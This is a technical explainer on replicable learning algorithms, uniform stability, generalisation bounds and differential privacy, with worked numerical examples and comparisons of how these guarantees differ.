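1. Use the shared randomness to choose a list of strings r₁, r₂, … for the original algorithm.
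2. Fix the first string and run the original algorithm many times on fresh samples.
3. Use the search for frequent items to check whether one output accounts for a majority of these runs. The random cut-off lies between 1/2 and 1 − η.
4. If there is such an output, return it. Otherwise, move on to the next string.

A good string has a canonical output that easily passes the test. A string with no majority output yields nothing in either run, so both runs move on to the next string. Borderline strings could cause a mismatch, but the random cut-off makes this unlikely. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of examples the original algorithm uses times 1/ρ², where ρ is the new, smaller value.

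The method depends on both runs trying the same strings in the same order. Without shared randomness, there is no general way to improve a weak guarantee. Chase and colleagues construct classes for which a learner can return one particular output 1% of the time and no learner can do better.

Ghazi and colleagues showed how to get from that weaker starting point to a high probability of a match by adding shared randomness at the end. Each run estimates how often the original algorithm returns each of its frequent outputs. It then draws one of them at random, giving the more frequent ones a much higher probability. These probabilities differ slightly between two runs, but correlated sampling, which uses the same randomness to draw from two similar distributions, usually gives both runs the same output.

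### Linear classifiers

An algorithm can estimate a single number replicably by rounding it to a point on a grid along a line. A **linear classifier** has a weight for each feature of an example, such as the number of times a particular word appears in an email, and labels the example according to whether the weighted sum of its features is positive. Making the classifier replicable means rounding all its weights at once.

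Impagliazzo and colleagues start with a simple learner that scales each example's feature vector to length 1, multiplies it by its label (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. If the data have a margin, meaning that no example is too close to the boundary between the labels, the sum gives weights that do slightly better than guessing. Sums from two large samples are close after scaling, so a random partition of the space into cells will probably put them in the same cell. Both runs then return the same point for that cell.

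The shape of the cells matters more as the number of dimensions d grows. With cubes of side 1, the probability of separating two points a small distance x apart can reach about x√d. For points 0.001 apart in 10,000 dimensions, that is 10%. A partition called a foam, which other researchers had developed for a different problem, has rounder cells that still fill the space without gaps. In any number of dimensions, it separates points x apart with probability below about 6.3x, which is 0.63% in this example. But the time needed to construct it grows exponentially with d.

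A rule that is slightly better than guessing is not very useful, so the next stage is **boosting**, which trains a series of these weak rules, each focused on examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. If both runs produce the same first rule, they give each kind of example the same weight when training the second. The second rule will then probably match too, as will later rules by the same reasoning.

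This chain can break if the two runs use different amounts of randomness. One step in boosting draws examples at random and keeps some of them, and how many random numbers it uses depends on the data. If the program took its random numbers in sequence from one string, the next step would start at a different place in each run, and the runs would no longer share their randomness. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore reserve a separate part of the string for each step. An ordinary training program that sets one seed at the start could easily lose its shared randomness in this way.

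Under the 2022 bounds for the full procedure, going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the data requirement by about 13 with foams and about 5,600 with cubes. Part of the gap between the two comes from a crude step in the analysis of the cubes. Halving the margin multiplies the requirement by about 350 with foams.

*From Generative to Episodic* (2025), a later paper on replicable reinforcement learning, uses a different rounding method, which applies a random rotation to spread the rounding error evenly over the coordinates. For a given error per coordinate, the permitted distance between the two runs' estimates then shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, rather than with the square root, as it would with cubes.

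Svendsen does without a grid altogether. The shared string puts all the rules in a class in random order, and each run returns the first rule that looks good enough on its own data. The probability of a match has a simple form. If one run accepts a set of rules F and the other a set G, the first rule in the order that belongs to either set is equally likely to be any of them. The runs match exactly when that rule belongs to both sets, so the probability is

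|F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|.

If each run accepts 50 rules and 48 of them are the same, this is 48/52, or about 92%.

### Exact equality and neural networks

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, call the original definition "highly restrictive" for learning in general. Some very simple classes have no replicable learner, and where one exists, the extra data it needs can make it infeasible in high dimensions. They therefore study looser definitions, such as requiring two models to agree on most inputs.

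All the rounding methods above need two runs that are already close, which is a further problem for neural networks. A bank's two estimates of its fraud rate are close because averages converge as samples grow, but networks trained on different data show no sign of converging on one set of weights. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers disagreed on about 35% of images, which is too large a difference for rounding to remove.

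Even if the weights were close, there would be too many of them for rounding to work reliably. Suppose two networks have a million weights each, and each pair of corresponding weights differs by a thousandth of the width of a grid cell. The probability that a randomly shifted grid rounds every pair to the same value is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. To match 99% of the time, the weights would have to agree to within a hundred-millionth of a cell. Foams wouldn't help either, because the Euclidean distance between the two networks is a whole cell width, and at that distance the bound of 6.3x is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

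The definition allows the output to be something other than the weights, such as the function itself or a decision based on it. For example, two hospitals could each test the same published list of ten diagnostic models on their own patients, then use Svendsen's random ordering to pick one. They would probably pick the same model, even though neither could have trained it replicably.

Exact equality between outputs is worth requiring where it is achievable. Boosting works replicably because each step starts from the same point in both runs, whereas in network training a one-bit difference can grow into a different model. If the two outputs match, anything calculated from them without new data or randomness will match too.

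Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that equality is also easy to test. If 300 pairs of runs on data from one source all match, ρ for that source is probably below 1%, because a true mismatch rate of 1% would produce at least one mismatch 95% of the time. The test doesn't measure ρ for other sources, which might be closer to a borderline case.

Impagliazzo et al. and Ghazi et al. prove the guarantees for these methods mathematically but report no experiments on practical models such as image classifiers or language models. Their results therefore don't show how much data the methods would need on ordinary datasets, where borderline cases may be rare and the worst-case bounds may be far too pessimistic.

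## Algorithmic stability and performance on unseen data

A spam filter could store every training email and its label in a table, look up the label of any email it has stored, and classify every other email as legitimate. Building the table uses no random numbers, so the procedure is bitwise reproducible when rerun on the same data.

If half of all emails are spam and no email ever appears twice, the table makes no mistakes on its training sample and mislabels half of all new emails, a generalisation gap of 50 percentage points. Rerunning a computation on the same sample can reveal a fault in the computation, but only changing the sample can provide evidence about new data.

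### Uniform stability

One way to bound the generalisation gap is to show that it is small for every rule the learner could return. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), the other widely used way is to use algorithmic stability, which concerns only how the learner's output changes when the training set changes slightly.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the most common version. Let ℓ(h, z) be the loss of model h on example z, on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner A is **γ-uniformly stable** if

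|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every test example z. Bousquet and Elisseeff removed an example instead of replacing it. If removing any example changes the loss by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β.

The lookup table fails this test completely. If S′ is made by replacing one email in S with a spam email z that is not in S, the table built from S mislabels z and the table built from S′ labels it correctly, so γ = 1. The two tables agree on almost every other email, so the lookup table would appear almost perfectly stable if the definition averaged over new emails. The definition therefore has to cover every z, including the example that was swapped in.

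If the loss counts mistakes, it is always 0 or 1, so a learner without random choices can only have γ = 0 or γ = 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a continuous loss for classifiers that output a score whose sign gives the label. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and falls steadily to 0 as the score moves from zero to a chosen distance on the correct side. Since this loss is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the error rate.

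### Why stability limits the average gap

If a learner is γ-uniformly stable, its generalisation gap, averaged over samples, is at most γ. The proof swaps one example:

1. Draw a sample S of n examples and one extra example z′ from the same source.
2. The model A(S) has never met z′, so its average loss on z′ is its average risk.
3. Now replace the i-th example of S with z′, and call the new sample S⁽ⁱ⁾. The model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) did train on z′. Because all the examples come from the same source, its average loss on z′ equals the average loss of A(S) on its own i-th training example.
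4. Averaging step 3 over all n positions gives the average empirical risk.
5. The average gap is therefore the average difference between the losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′. The two samples differ in one example, so this difference is at most γ.

For the lookup table, the difference in step 5 averages 0.5, which is exactly its gap.

### Guarantees for a single training run

A small average gap could hide a few samples with very large gaps. Bousquet and Elisseeff ruled this out with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent inputs. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most 2γ + 1/n, and the inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

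gap ≤ γ + (2nγ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The bound is useful when γ is about 1/n. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.046. But if γ is 1/√n, the bound stays near 3 however large the sample, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1.

Researchers took 24 years to remove this weakness. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the part of the bound due to stability from the order of γ√n to the order of √γ. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), they made it proportional to γ, apart from two logarithmic factors that grew with n. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, left only one such factor, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization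 Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, eliminated it. The gap is now known to be at most a constant multiple of

γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ) / n).

The constants still affect which bound is smaller. With a million examples, γ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the constants in Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's proof give a bound of about 0.42, while the 2002 formula gives 3.04. In the earlier case with 10,000 examples and γ = 0.0001, the new bound is 0.12 and the old one is smaller.

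Guarantees based on uniform stability alone can be improved only in their constants. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that some stable learners have a generalisation gap of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructs a stable learner whose gap matches the 2026 bound, up to constants, at practically every confidence level. The learner uses so many random features that occasionally one lines up with the training sample by chance, and the learner relies on it. This learner is impractical, but its existence means that a better guarantee for a practical algorithm has to use some further fact about the algorithm or its data.

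### Stable but not replicable, and the reverse

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that the penalty makes the method uniformly stable, with γ proportional to 1/(λn) when the features and outcomes are bounded.

The simplest case has a single weight w and makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose a clinic wants to predict the share of appointments that a patient will miss, and ȳ is the average share in its sample. The weight that minimises the penalised error is

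w = ȳ / (1 + λ).

With 10,000 patients and λ = 0.1, replacing one patient changes ȳ by at most 0.0001, so w changes by at most 0.000091 and the squared error on any patient by at most 0.00018. With this value of γ, the 2002 formula gives a gap of at most 0.071 with 99% probability.

If the clinic collected a fresh sample, though, it would get a different weight. Suppose the shares vary continuously with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight then has a standard deviation of 0.0027 from sample to sample, so one run might return 0.4127 and the next 0.4159. The probability that two runs return exactly the same number is zero. Sharing a random string wouldn't help, because ridge regression doesn't use one. Ridge regression is therefore stable but not replicable for any ρ below 1.

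Stability keeps the two weights close. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote an inequality by Steele, which implies that if replacing one example changes a number by at most c, the number's standard deviation over fresh samples of n examples is at most c√(n/2). Here that bound is 0.0064, a little over twice the true standard deviation. Rounding both weights to a shifted grid could then make them equal most of the time.

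Replicability does not imply uniform stability either. Suppose a learner receives 10,000 tosses of a coin. It returns a model that always predicts tails if exactly 5,000 are heads, and one that always predicts heads otherwise. Whatever the coin's bias, the probability of exactly 5,000 heads is at most 0.8%, so two runs on fresh samples differ at most 1.6% of the time. But changing one toss in a sample with 5,000 heads reverses every prediction. Replicability allows for such rare exceptions, but uniform stability covers every possible dataset, so γ = 1.

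### Stochastic gradient descent

Neural networks don't come from a formula that one can inspect in this way. Developers usually train them by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks one example or a small batch and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on it. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds how much replacing one training example can change the result.

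Since the procedure is random, they average the loss over the seed before comparing the two samples. In their proof, they compare two runs with the same initial weights and the same random choices, on samples S and S′ that differ in one example. Let G be the most the loss can change per unit of distance between weights, and let αₜ be the step size at step t.

1. The runs are identical until they reach the replaced example.
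2. When both runs use an example that S and S′ share, the step doesn't move their weights further apart. This holds if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough compared with its curvature.
3. When they use the replaced example, each run moves by at most αₜG, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αₜG. At any given step this happens with probability 1/n.
4. The average distance at the end is therefore at most (2G/n) times the sum of the step sizes. Multiplying by G gives the change in loss:

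γ ≤ (2G²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With G = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, γ grows by at most 0.02 per epoch, whatever the sample size n, so it is at most 0.2 after ten epochs. If a penalty like the one in ridge regression makes the loss curve upward strongly enough everywhere, the steps on shared examples bring the two runs closer together, and γ stays below a fixed multiple of 1/n however long training lasts.

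The proof gives both runs the same random choices, but the bound on the average loss also holds when their seeds are independent, because an average over seeds depends on each run separately. The individual models may still be very different. For example, the learner described earlier that picks model A or B by a coin toss has γ = 0, even though two runs with independent seeds can return different models. Replicability, by contrast, depends on the two runs sharing the random string.

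#### When the loss is not convex

For a neural network, step 2 fails. A step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αₜs, where s measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Hardt and colleagues can still bound γ if the loss stays between 0 and 1, both G and s are finite, and the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t for some constant c. The runs usually take many steps before they reach the replaced example, and by then the steps are too small to magnify the difference much. Up to constants, the result is

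γ ≲ T^(q/(q+1)) / n, where q = s · c.

With n = 10,000, T = 100,000 steps and G = c = 1, the full formula gives γ ≤ 0.089 for s = 1, but a useless bound of 4.1 for s = 10.

The condition on step sizes is also strict. After one epoch through 10,000 examples, the step size would have to be 10,000 times smaller than at the start. With a constant step size of 0.01 and s = 1, the same reasoning allows the distance to grow by 1% at every step, or by a factor with more than 400 digits over 100,000 steps. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, has no waiting period, and Hardt and colleagues show that it isn't uniformly stable for non-convex losses.

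They also trained pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and they called their bounds pessimistic. The distance grew faster when they put the replaced example at the very start of training, which is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' later finding that small changes matter most early in training.

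A change to training can still improve algorithmic stability while increasing sensitivity to perturbation. Weight decay tightens Hardt and colleagues' bound because it partly cancels s, but in Kwok and colleagues' experiments it led to higher loss barriers after a small perturbation. These results are compatible because two networks separated by a loss barrier can have almost the same loss on every example.

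### The problem of random labels

A deeper difficulty is that uniform stability has to hold for every possible dataset. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks can fit training images whose labels are random. Suppose there are ten classes and a network learns all its random labels perfectly. Its training error is 0, but its error on new randomly labelled images is 90%, because the images give no information about their labels. The average gap between training error and error on new data is at most γ for any source of data, so this training procedure must have γ ≥ 0.9.

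The same γ applies when the labels are real. A developer who trains the network on correctly labelled photographs might find a gap of 5 points, but uniform stability can't guarantee a gap smaller than 90 points. No proof can lower that figure, because the true value of γ is that large.

In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht accept the objection and conclude that uniform stability can't explain why large networks generalise. They leave open whether a weaker notion of stability that depends on the data could. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that bounds covering every setting of a network's weights are also useless, because some settings memorise noise.

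#### Weaker kinds of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff had already studied definitions that average over samples from D. If a classifier gives each new input the majority label of its k nearest training examples, removing one of the n training examples changes that label with probability at most k/n, or 0.05% for k = 5 and n = 10,000.

This is enough to show that the **leave-one-out error** is a good estimate of the risk. To calculate it, one removes each example in turn, retrains the model and tests it on the removed example. The training error may still be a poor estimate. In k-nearest neighbours with k = 1, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero whatever the risk, provided no two examples coincide.

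#### Calculating stability for one dataset

Recent work tries to measure stability on the data at hand instead of deriving it from general properties of the loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use software that follows a training run and keeps an interval for each weight. The interval is wide enough to contain the weight's value no matter which k training examples are replaced. The software then uses the final intervals to calculate how much the loss could differ between any two of the possible networks.

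The sample might be unusually stable by chance, so the analysis also includes datasets that differ from it in many examples, giving less weight to the more distant ones. With the default settings, the final bound on the average gap is about 5.2 times the weighted result at 99% confidence.

Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that are also guaranteed to hold. In their tests, an existing method that estimates stability numerically gave a supposed upper bound that repeatedly fell below the true gap.

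So far, the certified bounds are informative only for modest models, and no one has used this approach to obtain a useful bound for a large network trained from scratch. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker applied them to a toy dataset, to image classifiers and to the final classification layer on top of three frozen language models with one to a few billion parameters. The intervals widen with every layer and every training step, and can become too wide to be useful for deep networks or long runs. A change in training that improves the bound may therefore only have made the intervals easier to calculate.

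### Replicability implies generalisation

Impagliazzo and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation gap for replicable learners, with no conditions on the loss surface or the number of weights. Their short proof imagines a second run. Let S be the sample that a team collected, r the random string it used, and h = A(S; r) the resulting model.

1. Imagine another sample S₂ from the same source, and let h₂ = A(S₂; r) be the model it would have produced with the same string.
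2. The model h₂ doesn't depend on S, so S can serve as a test set for it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of h₂ exceeds its error on S by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.
3. Because the learner is ρ-replicable, h and h₂ are the same model with probability at least 1 − ρ.
4. With probability at least 1 − ρ − δ, neither failure happens, and

risk of h ≤ error of h on S + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

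The proof only requires that S₂ exist, so nobody has to collect it. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the last term is √(4.605/20,000), or about 0.015, so with probability at least 0.94, the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

This result also limits how well a replicable learner can fit random labels. In the example with ten classes, every model has a risk of 90%, so a replicable learner's training error would have to be at least 88.5% with the same probability. Neither a procedure that fits random labels perfectly nor the lookup table can therefore be replicable.

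If a team only wants to know its model's error, making the learner replicable is inefficient because it can multiply the data needed by 1/ρ². Testing any model on 10,000 held-out examples gives the same 1.5-point error bound with probability 0.99.

A model with a small gap can still have a large error. A filter that calls every email legitimate is perfectly replicable and has γ = 0, but if 40% of emails are spam, it is wrong on about 40% of both training and new emails. The lookup table has no training errors but a large gap. A team needs both a low training error and a reason to believe that the gap is small.

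### Asking many questions of one dataset

The bounds so far apply to a learner that uses its sample once. In practice, analysts use the results of one analysis to choose the next, which they test on the same examples.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people with 1,000 yes-or-no features, and both the features and the labels are fair coin tosses. An analyst measures how often each feature agrees with the label. Each measurement is typically within half a percentage point of the true 50%. The analyst then reverses every feature that agreed less than half the time and predicts each person's label by a majority vote of all 1,000 features. These predictions are right about 60% of the time on the same 10,000 people, but only 50% of the time on new people.

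An error of 10 points would be practically impossible for a question fixed in advance. It arises because the analyst based the last question on chance patterns in the sample, which the first 1,000 answers had revealed.

If each answer is replicable, it can reveal very little of this kind. Impagliazzo and colleagues compare two ways of answering m questions, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. One uses a single sample throughout and the other draws a fresh sample for every question. They prove that the total variation distance between the two resulting records of questions and answers is at most

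(m − 1)ρ.

We can show this by starting with one sample S for all the questions, then answering the first from a fresh sample instead. With the same random string, its answer changes with probability at most ρ. If it doesn't change, the analyst asks the same next question and the rest of the record stays the same. We then give the second question its own sample, then the third, and so on. After m − 1 changes, every question has a separate sample, and the probabilities of a difference add up to at most (m − 1)ρ.

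In the coin-toss example, a replicable method would round the agreement rates so coarsely that most features would get the same answer whether they agreed 49.6% or 50.4% of the time, so the analyst could no longer tell which ones to reverse.

Keeping the distance below 0.05 for 1,001 questions requires ρ = 0.00005. With the shifted grid, reducing ρ from 0.05 to that level multiplies the data requirement by a million, whereas using fresh samples for every question would multiply an ordinary requirement by about a thousand. The result is therefore most useful to a team that needs replicable answers anyway or can't collect separate samples.

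### Guarantees that survive further analysis

A low generalisation gap covers only a model's own predictions, not whatever else people derive from the model. Bun and colleagues describe a classifier that generalises well while encoding its training sample in the last digits of its parameters. For example, the clinic's weight of 0.4127 could continue with thousands more digits that encode every patient's record. The extra digits would barely affect the model's predictions, so the gap would stay small. But anyone who decoded them could build a lookup table that is perfect on the sample and useless on new data. Two stronger definitions rule this out.

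#### Perfect generalisation

A learner A is **(β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalising** if, for every source D, there is a distribution Sim_D over outputs such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample S drawn from D, the distribution of A(S) is (ε, δ)-close to Sim_D. Since Sim_D depends only on the source, anyone could in principle learn almost as much from the source as from the model.

The weight with hidden digits fails because each sample produces its own string of digits with certainty, so no single distribution can be close to the output for most samples. Ordinary ridge regression fails for the same reason, even though it is uniformly stable and its weights contain no hidden digits.

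The clinic can make its procedure perfectly generalising by adding noise to its weight. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the source, the weight before noise is within 0.015 of its population value for 99% of samples. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 by 0.015 changes it by a total variation distance of at most 0.06. The noisy procedure is therefore (0.01, 0, 0.06)-perfectly generalising, and the noise adds 0.01 to the average squared error.

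Adding noise to the learned weights does not make the algorithm replicable. If two runs on fresh samples use the same noise, their weights differ by exactly as much as they would without it. Getting identical outputs from the two runs' similar output distributions requires correlated sampling.

#### Max-information

The other definition compares the model's relationship to its own sample with its relationship to an unrelated one. A learner has **(ε, δ)-max-information** (for samples of independent draws) if, for every source D and every set O of pairs of an output and a sample,

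Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(A(S), S′) ∈ O] + δ,

where S′ is a second sample, independent of S.

Let O be the set of all pairs in which the model makes no mistakes on the sample. The lookup table paired with its own sample is always in O. If the table is paired with an unrelated sample of 10,000 emails, half of them spam on average, the pair is in O only if the table guesses every label correctly, which has probability 1 in 2^10,000. Unless δ is very close to 1, ε would have to be about 6,900.

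A moderate ε is enough for a useful guarantee, because a large gap between risk and sample error is very unlikely on an unrelated sample. Let O now contain every pair in which the model's risk exceeds its error on the sample by more than t. For an unrelated sample of size n, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of O by e^(−2nt²), so for the model's own sample it is at most e^(ε − 2nt²) + δ. With n = 10,000, ε = 10 and t = 0.027, the exponential term is about 1%. Except with probability of about 1% plus δ, the model's risk is therefore at most 2.7 percentage points above its training error, compared with 1.5 for a model independent of the sample.

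Both definitions hold under post-processing, meaning that any further calculation on the output has the same guarantee if it doesn't use the data again. If the analyst in the coin-toss example had received all 1,000 agreement rates from a procedure with ε = 10 and a negligible δ, the bound would also have applied to the final vote. With 99% probability, the vote's accuracy on the sample would have been at most 2.7 points above the true 50%, instead of 10.

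## Differential privacy compared with reproducibility

Differential privacy guarantees that a published model reveals almost nothing about any one training record, whatever the other records are. A patient whose record is in a hospital's training set wants this kind of guarantee. One about typical samples is of little use to them, because the hospital trains on one particular dataset, which may not be typical.

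A randomised algorithm A is **(ε, δ)-differentially private** if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed here, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. Suppose an outsider knows the dataset is either S or S′ and considers them equally likely. If δ = 0, seeing the output can raise the probability of either one to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. The parameter δ allows for rare failures. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, suggest thinking of ε as about 0.1 and δ as about 10⁻⁸, though experiments with neural networks often use a much larger ε.

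### Adding noise to a mean

The simplest private algorithms calculate an ordinary answer and add random noise to it. Suppose the clinic from the previous section wants to publish the average share of appointments that its 10,000 patients miss. Each patient's share is between 0 and 1, so replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.0001.

The clinic adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance x from its centre is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Moving the centre by 0.0001 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(0.0001/b). With b = 0.0002, this bound is e^0.5, so the published figure is (0.5, 0)-differentially private.

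The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. If patients' shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average already varies by 0.003 from sample to sample, so the noise makes little difference to its accuracy. With 100 patients, the same guarantee would need 100 times as much noise, but the sampling error would be only 10 times larger, so privacy reduces accuracy much more in small datasets.

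### Three differences from replicability

| | Differential privacy | Replicability |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between the runs | One record | The whole sample |
| Which datasets the guarantee covers | Every dataset | Typical samples from any source |
| What has to match | The distributions of outputs | The outputs themselves, when both runs share a random string |

Bun and colleagues point out that neither definition is simply stricter than the other. A replicable algorithm must return the same output even when every record changes, except on unusual samples. Differential privacy must hold on unusual samples too, but it concerns changes to only one record at a time and lets the output vary.

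Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* that privacy depends only on how likely each output is for each dataset, while replicability also depends on how the program uses its random numbers.

For example, the coin-toss program described earlier ignores its data, so two runs that share the toss always give the same answer. Suppose a second program also tosses a coin but reverses the result if its sample contains an odd number of spam emails. On any fixed sample, each program is equally likely to return either answer, so both are perfectly private. But if two runs of the second program share the toss and use fresh samples, they typically agree only about half the time.

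### Replicable but not private

An algorithm can be almost perfectly replicable and have no privacy. An example is an algorithm that returns 1 if its sample is exactly z₁, …, zₙ, a sequence of n distinct records chosen in advance, and 0 otherwise.

Under a source D, the probability of drawing the sequence is D(z₁) × … × D(zₙ). These n probabilities add up to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/nⁿ, reached when each is 1/n. Two runs give different outputs only if one of them receives the sequence, so the probability that they differ is at most 2/nⁿ, which is 2 in 10 billion for samples of ten records.

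When the algorithm receives the special sequence itself, replacing one record changes the output from 1 to 0 with certainty. If E is the event that the output is 1, the definition of privacy requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for every δ below 1.

This works only if the records are distinct. If the special sequence were 10,000 heads, a coin that lands heads 99.993% of the time would produce it in about half of all samples, and two runs would often disagree.

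A less contrived algorithm shows how the same gap could matter in practice. Depending on its random string, it either returns a fixed model (99% of the time) or publishes its entire training set (1%). Two runs with the same string differ at most 1% of the time, so ρ is 0.01. But every patient faces a 1% chance of exposure, a million times the δ of 10⁻⁸ that Gilbert and McMillan have in mind.

### Private but not replicable

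The clinic's noisy average, by contrast, is differentially private but not reproducible. If two runs use independent noise from a continuous distribution, they return exactly the same number with probability zero. Using the same noise in both runs doesn't help much, as with the noisy weight in the previous section, because the outputs still differ by the gap between the two sample averages.

The averages of two fresh samples can coincide if each record is a yes or a no. If 30% of patients missed their last appointment, two samples of 10,000 patients contain the same number who missed it about 0.6% of the time. Even with such records, the noisy average differs in more than 99% of reruns.

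For many problems, Bun and colleagues can convert a private algorithm into a replicable one, and vice versa. The conversion builds a new algorithm, so the clinic's original noisy average is still not repeatable.

### Why a private run needs a secret seed

Researchers often publish their random seeds so that others can repeat their results. Doing so leaves a replicable algorithm just as replicable, but it destroys the privacy of a differentially private one.

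Suppose the clinic publishes an average of 0.3021 together with its code and seed. Anyone can run the noise generator, find that it added 0.0004, and subtract this to get the true average of 0.3017. For 10,000 patients, that is a total of 3,017. If the clinic does the same after one more patient joins and the total rises to 3,017.9, the new patient must have missed 90% of their appointments.

Keeping the seed secret but using it for both releases is also unsafe, because the two figures then contain the same noise, which cancels when an outsider subtracts one from the other. The difference is (0.9 − 0.3017)/10,001, and anyone who knows the average to within 0.001 can recover the new patient's share almost as precisely. A team that fixes one seed for all its experiments, which is good practice for debugging, makes this mistake automatically.

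The same problem arises beyond averages, because an algorithm is deterministic once its seed is known. By the Hopkins and Moran argument described earlier, a deterministic algorithm must change its output when some single record is replaced, unless it returns the same output for every dataset. The datasets before and after that replacement give different outputs with certainty, so δ would have to be 1, which provides no privacy guarantee.

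A developer can still publish the code, the amount of noise and any random choices that the privacy proof doesn't rely on, which usually include a network's initial weights. To allow an exact rerun, the developer could give the noise seed in confidence to an auditor who already has access to the data.

#### Leaks from rounding

Keeping the seed secret doesn't guarantee privacy if the noise generator is faulty. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that privacy proofs often assume sampling from a continuous distribution, which no finite computer can do, and that such assumptions lead to leaks in practice.

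As an exaggerated example, suppose a generator produces noise only in multiples of 0.01. If the true average is 0.302, every possible output has a 2 in the third decimal place, and if it is 0.303, every output has a 3, so the last digit reveals which average is the true one, however large the noise is.

Floating-point noise has the same problem, though with much finer gaps. The computer can produce only certain noise values, and it rounds again after adding them to the average. Some outputs may then be possible with one dataset but impossible with its neighbour, which violates differential privacy for every finite ε when δ = 0. One remedy is to round the average to a fixed grid and then add a random whole number of grid steps, so that every dataset has the same possible outputs.

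### Training a network privately

For a neural network, nobody knows a useful limit on how much one record can change the finished weights. Developers therefore usually limit each record's influence during training. At every step, private gradient descent does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of examples and calculates the gradient for each one separately. The gradient is the direction and amount by which that example would change the weights.
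2. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit down to that limit.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise, in proportion to the limit, to every coordinate.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.

If the limit is 0.1, even an unusual example can move the sum by only 0.1, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Each step adds to the possible privacy loss, so ε grows as training continues.

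#### More noise, more arbitrary predictions

The noise also makes predictions vary between reruns, even when they would not vary without it. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measured this by retraining on the same data and changing only the randomness that provides privacy.

In most of their tests, Kulynych and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier with a single best solution, so any disagreement between models had to come from the noise added for privacy. They trained 5,000 models at each privacy level on four small datasets. The table shows results for the weakest and strongest privacy they tested. It halves their disagreement figures because they report twice the disagreement rate. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives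 50%.

| Task (training records) | AUC, ε = 2.5 | AUC, ε = 0.5 | Disagreement, ε = 2.5 | Disagreement, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (622) | 84.6% | 75.6% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Skin disease (268) | 82.7% | 62.2% | 35% | 48% |
| Contraceptive choice (1,104) | 68.5% | 57.5% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Credit approval (489) | 62.4% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 50% |

One record belonged to a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. About 84% of the models classified it correctly at ε = 2.5, but only 58% did at ε = 0.5, which is close to chance.

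Stronger privacy also reduced accuracy, and less accurate models can disagree on more examples. To separate the two effects, Kulynych and colleagues compared models with similar accuracy on artificial data. Stronger privacy still produced more disagreement. For some examples, the disagreement rate reached about 40% even though accuracy was only one percentage point below that of the best model without noise. Improving accuracy at the same ε might therefore leave many individual decisions just as arbitrary.

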